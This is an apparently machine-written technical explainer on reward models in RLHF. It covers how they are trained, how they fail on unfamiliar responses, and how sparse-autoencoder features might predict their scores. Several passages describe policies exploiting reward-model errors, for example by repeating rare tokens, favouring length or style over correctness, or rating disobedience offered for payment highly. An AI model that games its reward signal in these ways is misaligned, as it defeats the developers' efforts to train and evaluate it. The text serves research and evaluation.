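# Interpreting reward models and predicting how they score unfamiliar responses

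## What a reward model is and why it meets responses it was not trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. A higher reward should mean that people would prefer the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models on tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most readers can say which of two drafts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train the language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses receive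 higher rewards. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

Researchers who interpret reward models look inside the network for the properties of a response that determine its score. In RLHF, human preferences reach the policy through the reward, so a reward that depends on the wrong property, such as length or a confident tone, will train that property into the policy. A harder problem is whether researchers can use their findings to predict the reward for a kind of response that was not in the training data.

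### How developers build the score

Most reward models begin as an ordinary pretrained language model. Such a network splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer by layer, a long list of numbers for each token, its activation vector. An output layer then converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that output layer off and fit a reward head in its place, a single linear layer with one output. In the default design that Lambert describes, the head works on the final-layer activation vector of the last token, which can carry information from the whole prompt and response. With x for the prompt, y for the response and h(x, y) for that vector, the reward is

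r(x, y) = w_r · h(x, y) + b

where w_r is the head's list of weights and b a constant. If the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, a common size, the head has 4,097 parameters, against billions in the network below it. Whatever separates a good response from a poor one must therefore be present in h(x, y) already, and training usually adjusts the whole network along with the head.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. In the standard procedure, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes in detail, the instruction-following model writes two responses to a prompt and a human annotator marks the better one. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but no score. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, annotators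 ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which makes 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To get numbers out of choices, training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r as

P = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

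The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The function σ turns any margin into a probability between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss, which for each pair is −log P.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The margin is 1.0, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives a probability of 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the margin would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The steeper the loss is at a pair's margin, the more that pair changes the weights. The size of the slope is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order, 0.27 for the pair with margin 1.0, and only 0.05 for a pair with margin 3.0. Most of the change during training therefore comes from pairs that the network still ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally, and pairs with a wide correct margin add little.

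The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since each pair compares two responses to a single prompt. For example, scores of 5.0 and 4.0 for two poems give the same loss as scores of −2.0 and −3.0 for two recipes, and the training data don't compare the poems with the recipes. A reward model's preferences are therefore defined only between responses to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the related point that the absolute value of such a reward has no intrinsic meaning as a probability.

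### How the score steers a policy

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. "Better" here usually means better than the policy's average on that prompt, so the arbitrary constant drops out again. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

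The first term is the average reward. The second subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a procedure called rejection sampling. One variant selects the highest-scoring responses across all prompts together. The constant for each prompt, which the comparisons never fixed, does not cancel in that ranking and can affect which responses are selected. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, the top five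 scores include two responses to one prompt and none to another.

Both uses move the policy's output away from the training pairs. Suppose the policy produces a certain kind of response once in a hundred tries. The probability that it appears at least once among 64 draws is 0.47, so if the reward model scores it above everything else, best-of-64 returns it on nearly half of all prompts. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update changes what the policy writes next, and a response that was rare at the start can become common enough for later updates to reinforce it. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically covers a much greater KL distance than best-of-N.

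Leike, Krueger and colleagues described this problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), before reward models became standard in chatbots. Machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. Leike and colleagues argued that a reward model must also be accurate in situations the agent has never visited. It must score untried good behaviour high enough to encourage the agent to try it, and untried bad behaviour low enough to discourage it. They gave an example from Atari games, where the predicted reward can be compared with the true score. Ibarz and colleagues had frozen a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Over time the reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. Collecting feedback while the agent trains helps, because the new comparisons cover the agent's current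 behaviour, but Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution to the distribution shift itself.

Ackermann and colleagues give a short argument for why this problem arises in language models. Let θ° be the reward-model weights that best fit human preferences on the starting model's responses, and θ* the weights that best fit them on the current policy's responses. By definition, θ° cannot have a lower loss than θ* on the current policy's responses, and the two losses are typically equal only before the first update. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses does not close the gap, because the weights fitted to them still approach θ°. The argument assumes that no setting of the weights reproduces human preferences exactly, since such a setting would be the best fit on both sets of responses. This assumption seems safe for networks trained on people's choices.

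Their remedy gives a pair more weight when the current policy is more likely than the starting model to produce both of its responses. This needs no new labels, and it gave better final policies in experiments on summarisation and chatbot dialogue. But reweighting cannot supply comparisons that nobody made, and a finite set of pairs has no examples of many kinds of response. The starting model could in principle have written any of them, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible text. "Unseen" is therefore best read as absent or nearly absent from the pairs.

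A reward can stay accurate as the policy drifts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that, on questions with an answer key, a reward taken from a language-model judge stayed close to the changing policy's true accuracy for 100 training steps. Whether a given reward model stays accurate has to be tested, and the result may depend on what makes the responses unfamiliar.

### Three sources of novelty

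Sometimes the prompt is new. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, which Lambert thinks were probably separate from those in the reward model's comparisons, though OpenAI did not document this. New prompts of the same general kind need not cause trouble, but a change of task is more serious, as when a reward model trained on comparisons of news summaries has to score answers to medical questions. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward rises while the true quality falls. A change of task can cause trouble even when the responses are ordinary and no one has optimised anything.

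A familiar prompt can also receive a new kind of response. The training pairs reflect the style of whichever model wrote them. In one of Lambert's examples, an early chatbot answers a question about sleeping better with a single sentence of advice, while a recent one gives headings, a numbered list for tonight and a set of daily habits. If every training pair compared two short paragraphs, the annotators never indicated whether they like headings, but the reward model will still score a response that has them. This mismatch occurs in ordinary practice because some implementations of rejection sampling pool responses from several models.

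Optimising a policy against a reward model favours responses that score highly, which changes the errors the model makes. The reward can be written as the quality that annotators would see plus an error. These errors may average to zero over responses drawn without regard to the score, but not over responses selected for high scores, because a large positive error makes a response more likely to be selected. Optimisation can therefore produce text that no person would write and no annotator was shown. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because those tokens raise the score. He also reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. A policy trained against one of the reward models at first improved its scores on both. After about 150,000 training samples, its gains on the first model stopped carrying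 over to the second, so some of those gains came from errors specific to the first model.

A real training run mixes all three, but it is useful to distinguish them because a feature-based explanation that predicts scores well on new prompts may still fail on optimised responses, since selection pushes those towards the reward model's mistakes.

### Scalar scores, written judgements and checkable answers

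A scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, is one of several ways to supply a reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check the answer against a known solution instead of using a learned score. For open-ended work, a language model can act as a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a verdict, or it can grade a response against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend structured rewards beyond checkable domains, but says the results depend strongly on the judge that applies them. Developers also combine methods. The last reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests.

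Scalar models are still widely used in preference-based training. The Bradley-Terry form "dominates current practice" according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) places scalar models at the top of RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward models. Lambert, in the edition of September 2026, also finds that generative reward models tend to trail on such tests. Scalar models need little compute, since one pass through the network yields the score. However, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that they don't explain why one response won, and that they are often strong on test items that resemble their training data. Their test results may therefore not carry over to unseen responses.

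*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls scalar rewards structurally inadequate, partly based on a result that over-optimisation originates among the highest-scoring responses, where a scalar model cannot reliably tell excellent responses from good ones. This is a serious objection to optimising the score without limit, but a weaker reason to stop studying such scores, because many systems use them and a rubric's grades are usually combined into one number too. A written judgement doesn't settle what a verdict depends on either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the reasoning often justifies a biased decision after the fact and plays no part in causing it. Whichever kind of reward they use, researchers have to look at the network or at how its output changes to find out what a score depends on.

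### Features, sparse autoencoders and attribution

An activation vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to something recognisable in the text. A feature is one such direction, together with how strongly it is active on a given text. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, report one feature that is active on technical and analytical passages, and another that is active where a response discusses privacy, respect or responsible communication. Such features are easier to interpret than single entries of the vector, which rarely mean anything on their own, or the whole vector, which combines too many meanings at once.

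A sparse autoencoder finds the directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zhang and colleagues' dictionary had sixteen times as many directions as the vector has entries. Researchers don't specify in advance which properties the directions should represent. To label the directions after training, Zhang and colleagues collected the passages on which each one was active and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a description. The description is a guess about what the passages have in common, and it can be wrong even when the direction is real and useful.

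Attribution divides a reward among the features. This is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of feature strengths, as in the model Zhang and colleagues built, where the reward head sits directly on the sparse autoencoder's features. A feature with strength 2.0 and weight 0.3 then adds 0.6 to the reward. In an ordinary reward model, a feature from a middle layer passes through the later layers before it affects the score, so researchers have to estimate its contribution. Attributing a preference means measuring how much each feature adds to the margin between two responses. In the simple weighted sum, a feature that is equally strong in both responses adds nothing to the margin.

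All of this explains a score that the network has already given. Predicting new scores is harder, as the technical feature shows. It has a positive weight, and Zhang and colleagues label it "calculations and programming". Two of the three passages they print for it end in a boxed final answer, as in a worked maths exercise. The feature might track mathematical reasoning, or it might track something closer to the box. The two readings predict the same scores on ordinary maths responses, but different scores for a sound derivation with no box or a muddled one that ends with a box. A policy might start to produce such responses once the feature increases its reward.

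Anyone who already has a response can find its score by running the reward model. Developers who are about to train a policy do not yet have the responses it will write, and they want to know which kinds will score too high before thousands of updates have made those kinds common. Leike and colleagues saw a similar advantage in learning the reward separately from the policy, because whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. A scalar reward model is hard to understand in this way. It returns a number for any text, including a page of random characters or an answer in a language absent from its training pairs, and the number doesn't show whether it is a guess. The question is whether someone who knows the network's features can predict which of two unfamiliar responses will score higher, and by roughly how much.

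## Choosing unseen response types and deciding what counts as a correct prediction

To test whether features predict scores on unfamiliar responses, researchers choose a response type absent from the reward model's training data, write down a prediction for each new pair, and only then compute the rewards. The order matters because a sparse autoencoder has so many features that some will probably match the scores by chance. A dictionary sixteen times the size of a 4,096-entry activation vector has 65,536 features. Suppose that all of them are unrelated to the reward and that each favours one response in every pair at random. The probability that a given feature matches the reward model's choice on at least 70 of 100 pairs is about 0.00004, so two or three features in the dictionary would be expected to do so by chance. Anyone who sees the scores first can find those features and write a plausible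 explanation for them. Researchers who predict in advance have to specify the features, the direction of their effect and the pairs to which it applies.

### Choosing a type and showing that it is absent

The most informative response types are those for which two interpretations of the same feature predict different scores. For Zhang and colleagues' maths feature, one such type is a sound derivation without a boxed answer. Each type also needs a definition strict enough for a second person to sort responses by it, such as "ends in a boxed expression" rather than "feels like a textbook".

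To show that a response type is absent from the preference data, researchers have to search the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, because a random sample can miss rare examples. If a random sample of 3,000 pairs contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 3,000 (the 95% upper limit), or about 80 examples in a set of 80,000 pairs. Even if a full search finds none, the underlying language model has probably read similar text in pretraining.

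New wording alone does not make a response new to the network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analysed a reward model in which only the reward head learns. After one small training step on a preference pair, the reward of any other response changes by an amount proportional to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the last activation vector. The words matter only through these vectors. A paraphrase may share no words with the training pairs and still have almost the same vector as a familiar response, and then its score is hardly a test of anything.

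Many developers do not release their training pairs, so outsiders cannot search them for a response type. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a substitute that needs only the rewards of the two responses in a pair, −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), and treated a high value as a sign of unfamiliar text. When they compared a pair of translated responses with a pair in the original English, the value was higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that a response type was absent from training. The value also changes when the same constant is added to every reward, and preference training does not determine that constant.

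A new test set does not guarantee new response types either. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased user queries, and Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. This makes the prompts independent of the tests that people later run on the trained policy. It does not show what was in the training pairs of any of the 100 or more reward models they scored, so anyone testing predictions about a particular model has to search that model's training pairs for the response type in question.

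### Winners, margins and agreement with people

The easiest thing to predict is which of two responses the reward model scores higher. Accuracy is the share of pairs predicted correctly, counting each tie as half correct, and guessing gives 50%.

Predicting the size of the margin is harder than predicting which response scores higher, but often more useful. Suppose that adding headings raises a model's reward by 0.3 and a flattering opening raises it by 1.2. An account that predicts 0.5 for each correctly identifies the higher-scoring response in both cases, but a developer relying on it wouldn't learn that flattery raises the reward four times as much as headings. Margins from different reward models have different scales, so Razin and colleagues divide them by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on the dataset. Predicted and actual margins can then be compared by their average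 absolute difference in these units.

A prediction of a reward model's score can be correct even when the score itself is wrong, so whether the model agrees with people is a separate question. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one reward model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, received 4.48. A version made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" received 4.47. A longer version with the same error received 4.66. The rule "the longest response wins" correctly predicts which response scored highest here, even though that response is false.

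Razin and colleagues produced a more extreme case with implicit reward models, which compute the reward from a language model's probabilities. They trained the models to score statements of agreement above statements of disagreement, then reworded the statements, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 2%. By the human standard, the models failed almost completely, but an observer who had predicted the reversal would have been right about which statement scored higher in about 98% of cases. Developers most need such predictions because they identify what a policy could exploit.

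Most published tests measure agreement with labels. They show where reward models go wrong, but not whether anyone could have predicted these errors from the network's features. Agreement with labels is also an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model is in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a test set with human preferences on 18,593 prompts. It reports that, among top models, scores on the original *RewardBench* (2024) correlate negatively with the results of RLHF.

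### Reward models under distribution shift, 2023 to 2024

The broadest early study is *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023). It contains 69 distribution shifts, each made of a source dataset for training a reward model and a target dataset for testing it. In some shifts, the source and target differ greatly. A reward model built on Meta's language model LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming tasks chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Other shifts test for a particular mistake. In one, the preferred response is always the shorter of the two in the source data and the longer in the target data. In another, the prompt offers the responder $100 to disobey an instruction, and models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the disobedient response the higher score.

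Clymer and colleagues traced much of this to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one in four, and it is lower for more predictable text. The rule "the response with lower perplexity wins" matched the trained reward model's choice on 70% of target pairs, while the correct labels, which the reward model was meant to reproduce, matched its choice on only 66%.

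The cause is less certain. If the reward models had learned from the source data to favor low perplexity, they should have shared more of the rule's mistakes where the rule had worked well in training, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that reward models tend to learn features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence for this weak.

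They also selected 15 diverse shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, and compared ways of improving the result. The best method uses the difference between the average activations of good and bad responses as a probe. On familiar data, it was less accurate than fine-tuning (86% against 94%). It was more accurate on the shifted targets, but still performed near or below chance on 6 of the 15. These shifts were chosen because they were difficult, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how often reward models fail on unseen response types in general.

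In GENIES the prompts and responses usually change together. LeVine and colleagues changed them separately by translating English source texts (the prompts), summaries (the responses), or both into French, Spanish and German. Changing the responses lowered accuracy more than changing the prompts. Their reward model chose the better summary in 72.3% of the original pairs, 70.3% when only the source texts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were.

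LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration, using the Bradley-Terry probability as the model's confidence in its choice. To compute the calibration error, they sorted the pairs into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. The error was 14.5% on the original pairs and 20.0% with translated summaries. When they replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the responses, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and the calibration error became smaller than on clean text. That low error doesn't show that the reward model is good, because a model that is right half the time and 50% confident is perfectly calibrated. Moderately unfamiliar responses suit a prediction test better than heavily damaged ones, because the model is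 overconfident on them and people can still tell which response is better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models, which have a reward head, with the implicit reward from direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained policy defines an implicit reward, β · log(p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give a response. The models had 2 and 7 billion parameters. To shift the responses, the researchers kept the prompts and had a different language model answer them. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Explicit reward models did better in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and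 in over 90% of those on shifted data. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

### What later studies count as new

A year later, Razin and colleagues qualified this result by distinguishing new wording from new subject matter. They trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. When they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, explicit models were right on 66.5% of pairs and implicit models on 60.2%. On mathematics and code, implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. Models trained only on mathematics were close to chance on chat and code, whether the reward was explicit or implicit. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), likewise treats shifts in the response, the question and the domain as separate problems. A single accuracy for "out-of-distribution"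 data can therefore hide opposite effects, so a prediction test should report each response type separately.

*RM-Bench* tests reward models on new combinations of style and correctness. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the correct and incorrect responses, each in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response is more elaborate in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. The reward model with the best average in 2024 scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. This design suits feature research because content and style vary separately.

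Malik and colleagues changed the prompts and the format. Most items in RewardBench 2 have one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the chance rate to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. One of its six parts also tests the margins between scores. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Across 113 reward models, the overall score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. It predicted performance in reinforcement learning much less well, especially when the reward model and the policy started from different language models.

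A more recent approach defines novelty by disagreement between reward models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rewrote prompts from six benchmarks, collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, and selected the pairs on which two reward models' margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged which response was better. The ranking changed a great deal. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the main table for RewardBench 2, came last of ten and agreed with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, as one would expect if almost every selected pair has one reward model agreeing with the judge and the other disagreeing. The method finds informative pairs but cannot measure how often they occur, so the 24.9% figure does not mean that the Skywork model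 is wrong on three quarters of unfamiliar responses.

### Length, perplexity and other simple predictors

A feature account may predict 70% of winners correctly without capturing anything beyond response length. A feature labelled "thorough explanation" will usually be more active on longer responses, so if the reward model favours length, the feature will predict its scores whether or not thoroughness affects them. Perplexity raises the same difficulty, since any language model can compute it without access to the reward model, and in GENIES it was enough to predict 70% of the winners. A feature account's labels count as an explanation only if it predicts better than both length and perplexity on the same pairs.

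How well these rules work depends on the reward model. The published RM-Bench figures give a rough estimate of how often the rule "the more elaborate style wins" matches a reward model's choices. This is nearly a length rule, because the elaborate versions are longer on average. On easy comparisons the rule picks the correct response, so it matches the reward model whenever the reward model is right. On hard comparisons it picks the incorrect response, so it matches whenever the reward model is wrong. The table averages these two match rates and compares the result with that of the rule "the correct response wins". The scores in its last two rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which trained the Gemma model and took the other model's figures from earlier work.

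| Reward model | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Winners called by style | Winners called by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard training | 87.6% | 42.4% | 73% | 65% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 93.5% | 52% | 96% |

For the first two models, style alone predicts the higher-scoring response more often than correctness does. For the third, whose developers used a set of 40 million preference pairs, style is almost useless for prediction and correctness is very hard to beat. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that hard accuracy rises with parameter count, from 54.8% to 70.1%, among its models built on Qwen3. Researchers therefore have to remeasure how well these simple rules work for each reward model.

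A smaller reward model trained on the same data is another predictor that takes little compute. Clymer and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy across the 69 shifts had a correlation of 0.95 with the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.90. These correlations compare accuracies on whole datasets, and agreement on single pairs could be lower.

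The GENIES leaderboard already subtracts the accuracy of a simple rule, the perplexity rule, from a method's accuracy on the target data. It then divides the difference by the accuracy that the model reaches after training on target examples. On the 15 selected shifts, ordinary fine-tuning scored 4% on this measure and the activation probe scored 12%, out of a possible 48%. The same subtraction works for predictions of a reward model's scores if the reward model's own choices replace the correct labels.

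### Comparing two predictors on the same pairs

Suppose a feature account and a length rule each predict the winner in 100 new pairs. The feature account gets 78 right and the length rule 74. Because we have both predictions for every pair, we can cross-tabulate the results.

| | Length rule right | Length rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature account right | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| Feature account wrong | 10 | 12 | 22 |
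| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The 64 pairs that both predictors got right and the 12 that both got wrong carry no information about which is better. The other 24 pairs split 14 to 10. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this situation, calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. The probability of 14 or more heads in 24 tosses is 0.27, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to 0.54. If the two predictors were equally good, more than half of such experiments would therefore show a difference at least this large. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −6 to +14 percentage points, so the data do not show whether the feature account and the length rule differ in accuracy.

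With 24 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 18 to 6 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the rates in the table are the true ones, an experimenter needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Scoring that many takes little computation, but writing the responses and the predictions may take a lot of work. To reduce that work, an experimenter can borrow the selection rule of Luo and colleagues and keep only the pairs on which the feature account and the length rule disagree. About 280 pairs are then enough. Accuracy on these pairs doesn't estimate accuracy on the whole response type, so the experimenter also needs a smaller random sample for that.

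The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Predictions about ten rewrites of an answer to one prompt may all be right or wrong for the same reason, so counting them as ten observations overstates the evidence. The simplest remedy is to take each pair from a different prompt.

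## Which preferences the training comparisons fix and which they leave open

A reward model can learn from a preference pair only through the differences between the two responses. If a property is the same in both responses of every pair, any effect it has on the score must come at least partly from something other than the annotators' choices. Anyone who has the pairs can look for such properties before examining the model's internals.

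### Weights that training leaves where they started

In the simplest reward model, the features stay fixed and only a linear head on them learns. The reward is r = w · f + b, where f lists how strong each feature is in a response and w holds one weight per feature. Let d be the difference in feature strengths, f(chosen) − f(rejected), so that the margin is w · d. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

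Δw = η · (1 − σ(w · d)) · d

The factor multiplying d is a single positive number, so each step is a multiple of d, the feature difference. When a feature is equally strong in both responses, its entry in d is zero and the step does not change its weight. If this holds for every pair, the weight keeps its starting value in training without weight decay. Weight decay multiplies all weights by a number just below 1 at each step, which pulls them towards zero, but often very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a weight of 0.4 is still about 0.3996 after 10,000 steps.

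Suppose two runs train on the same pairs and differ only in their random starting weights. In both runs, the weight on a clarity feature ends at 1.0. The weight on a verse feature starts at +0.4 in one run and −0.4 in the other, and training doesn't change it because the annotators compared poems only with equally poetic poems and prose only with prose. In one training pair, two poems have clarity 3 and 1, and both have verse strength 2. The verse feature adds 0.8 to both rewards in the first run and subtracts 0.8 from both in the second, so the margin is 2.0 in each run. The margins match on every other training pair for the same reason.

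A policy then answers a question about sleep with a poem, and the feature has strength 5 in that answer. It adds 2.0 to the reward in the first run and subtracts 2.0 in the second. The first reward model therefore gives the poem an 88% chance of beating an equally clear prose answer, while the second gives it 12%, and the training pairs provide no evidence for one figure over the other.

Training comparisons also leave preferences open when two features always vary together, however much they vary. Suppose that in Zhang and colleagues' maths example, sound reasoning and a boxed answer differ by the same amount in every pair. Each training step then changes both weights equally. If the weights for reasoning and box start at 0.4 and −0.4 in one run and at −0.4 and 0.4 in another, and training adds 1.0 to each, they end at 1.4 and 0.6 in the first run and 0.6 and 1.4 in the second. The weights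 sum to 2.0 in both runs, so both give the same score differences on the training pairs. But if a sound derivation without a box is compared with a muddled one that has a box, each with its one feature at strength 1, the first run scores the sound derivation 0.8 higher and the second scores the boxed one 0.8 higher.

In real datasets, a property is seldom exactly the same in both responses of every pair. If it differs in twenty pairs out of 80,000, those twenty each change its weight slightly, and together the changes may or may not outweigh the starting value. So it is better to ask how strongly the pairs constrain a weight than whether they constrain it at all.

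### What changes when the whole network learns

When the layers below the head learn as well, the same reasoning applies to every weight in the network. Let g(y) be the list of numbers that describes how much the reward of response y would change with each weight. After one small step on a pair with margin m, the reward of a new response changes by approximately

η · (1 − σ(m)) · g(new) · (g(chosen) − g(rejected))

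When training updates only the head, g is the last activation vector, as in Razin and colleagues' analysis. When training updates every layer, the product is almost never exactly zero because all texts pass through the same weights, so training on prose also changes the scores of verse.

Training on comparisons of one kind of text can also change the reward for another kind that the comparisons left out. The direction of that change depends largely on how the pretrained network already processes the two kinds. Suppose annotators often rejected jokes, and the network processes verse and jokes in similar ways. Training that lowers the reward for jokes will then lower it for verse too, and the reward model will penalise poems even though annotators never saw any. If another pretrained network processes verse more like careful literary prose, the same comparisons could raise its reward.

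### Reading the preferences out of the pairs

Searching the pairs for verse is easy, but such searches find only the gaps that someone thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for automatically listing how the paired responses differ. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure (properties that differ between the two responses) from the preferences annotators express (properties that predict which response they chose).

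The method first uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts one response's list from the other's. The researchers train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the property that the feature represents. Training the autoencoder uses no labels, so researchers can do it before paying annotators.

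In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and describes how the two responses in each pair differ. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgements correlate with the feature's actual strength. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. The third step uses logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that annotators choose a response, with the difference in word count held constant.

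Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets: votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF (the dialogue data of Bai and colleagues), PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The table gives some of the features they found. Win rate is the predicted chance that annotators choose the response with more of the feature.

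| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists or bold type | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
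| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1% | 12% |
| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The datasets conflict on refusals and jokes. LMArena voters vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer responses that deflect unethical requests. Jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix these sources, so a reward model's score for a joking answer may depend on the proportions of the mixture.

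The way a dataset's responses are generated limits which preferences it can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so its responses differ in content and much less in style. Even if they had judged more pairs, PRISM's annotators could hardly have expressed many of the preferences that Community Alignment records.

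A dataset can show no preference for a property either because the property differed between responses but barely affected the choice, or because it never differed. In Community Alignment, for example, responses differed in how much they were tailored to a person's circumstances, but this had little effect on which one people chose. In a linear reward model, training on such pairs moves the property's weight towards whatever value fits indifference, usually near zero, so a developer can reasonably predict a small effect. If the property never differed, the comparisons don't affect its weight, and the labels give a developer no basis for predicting its effect.

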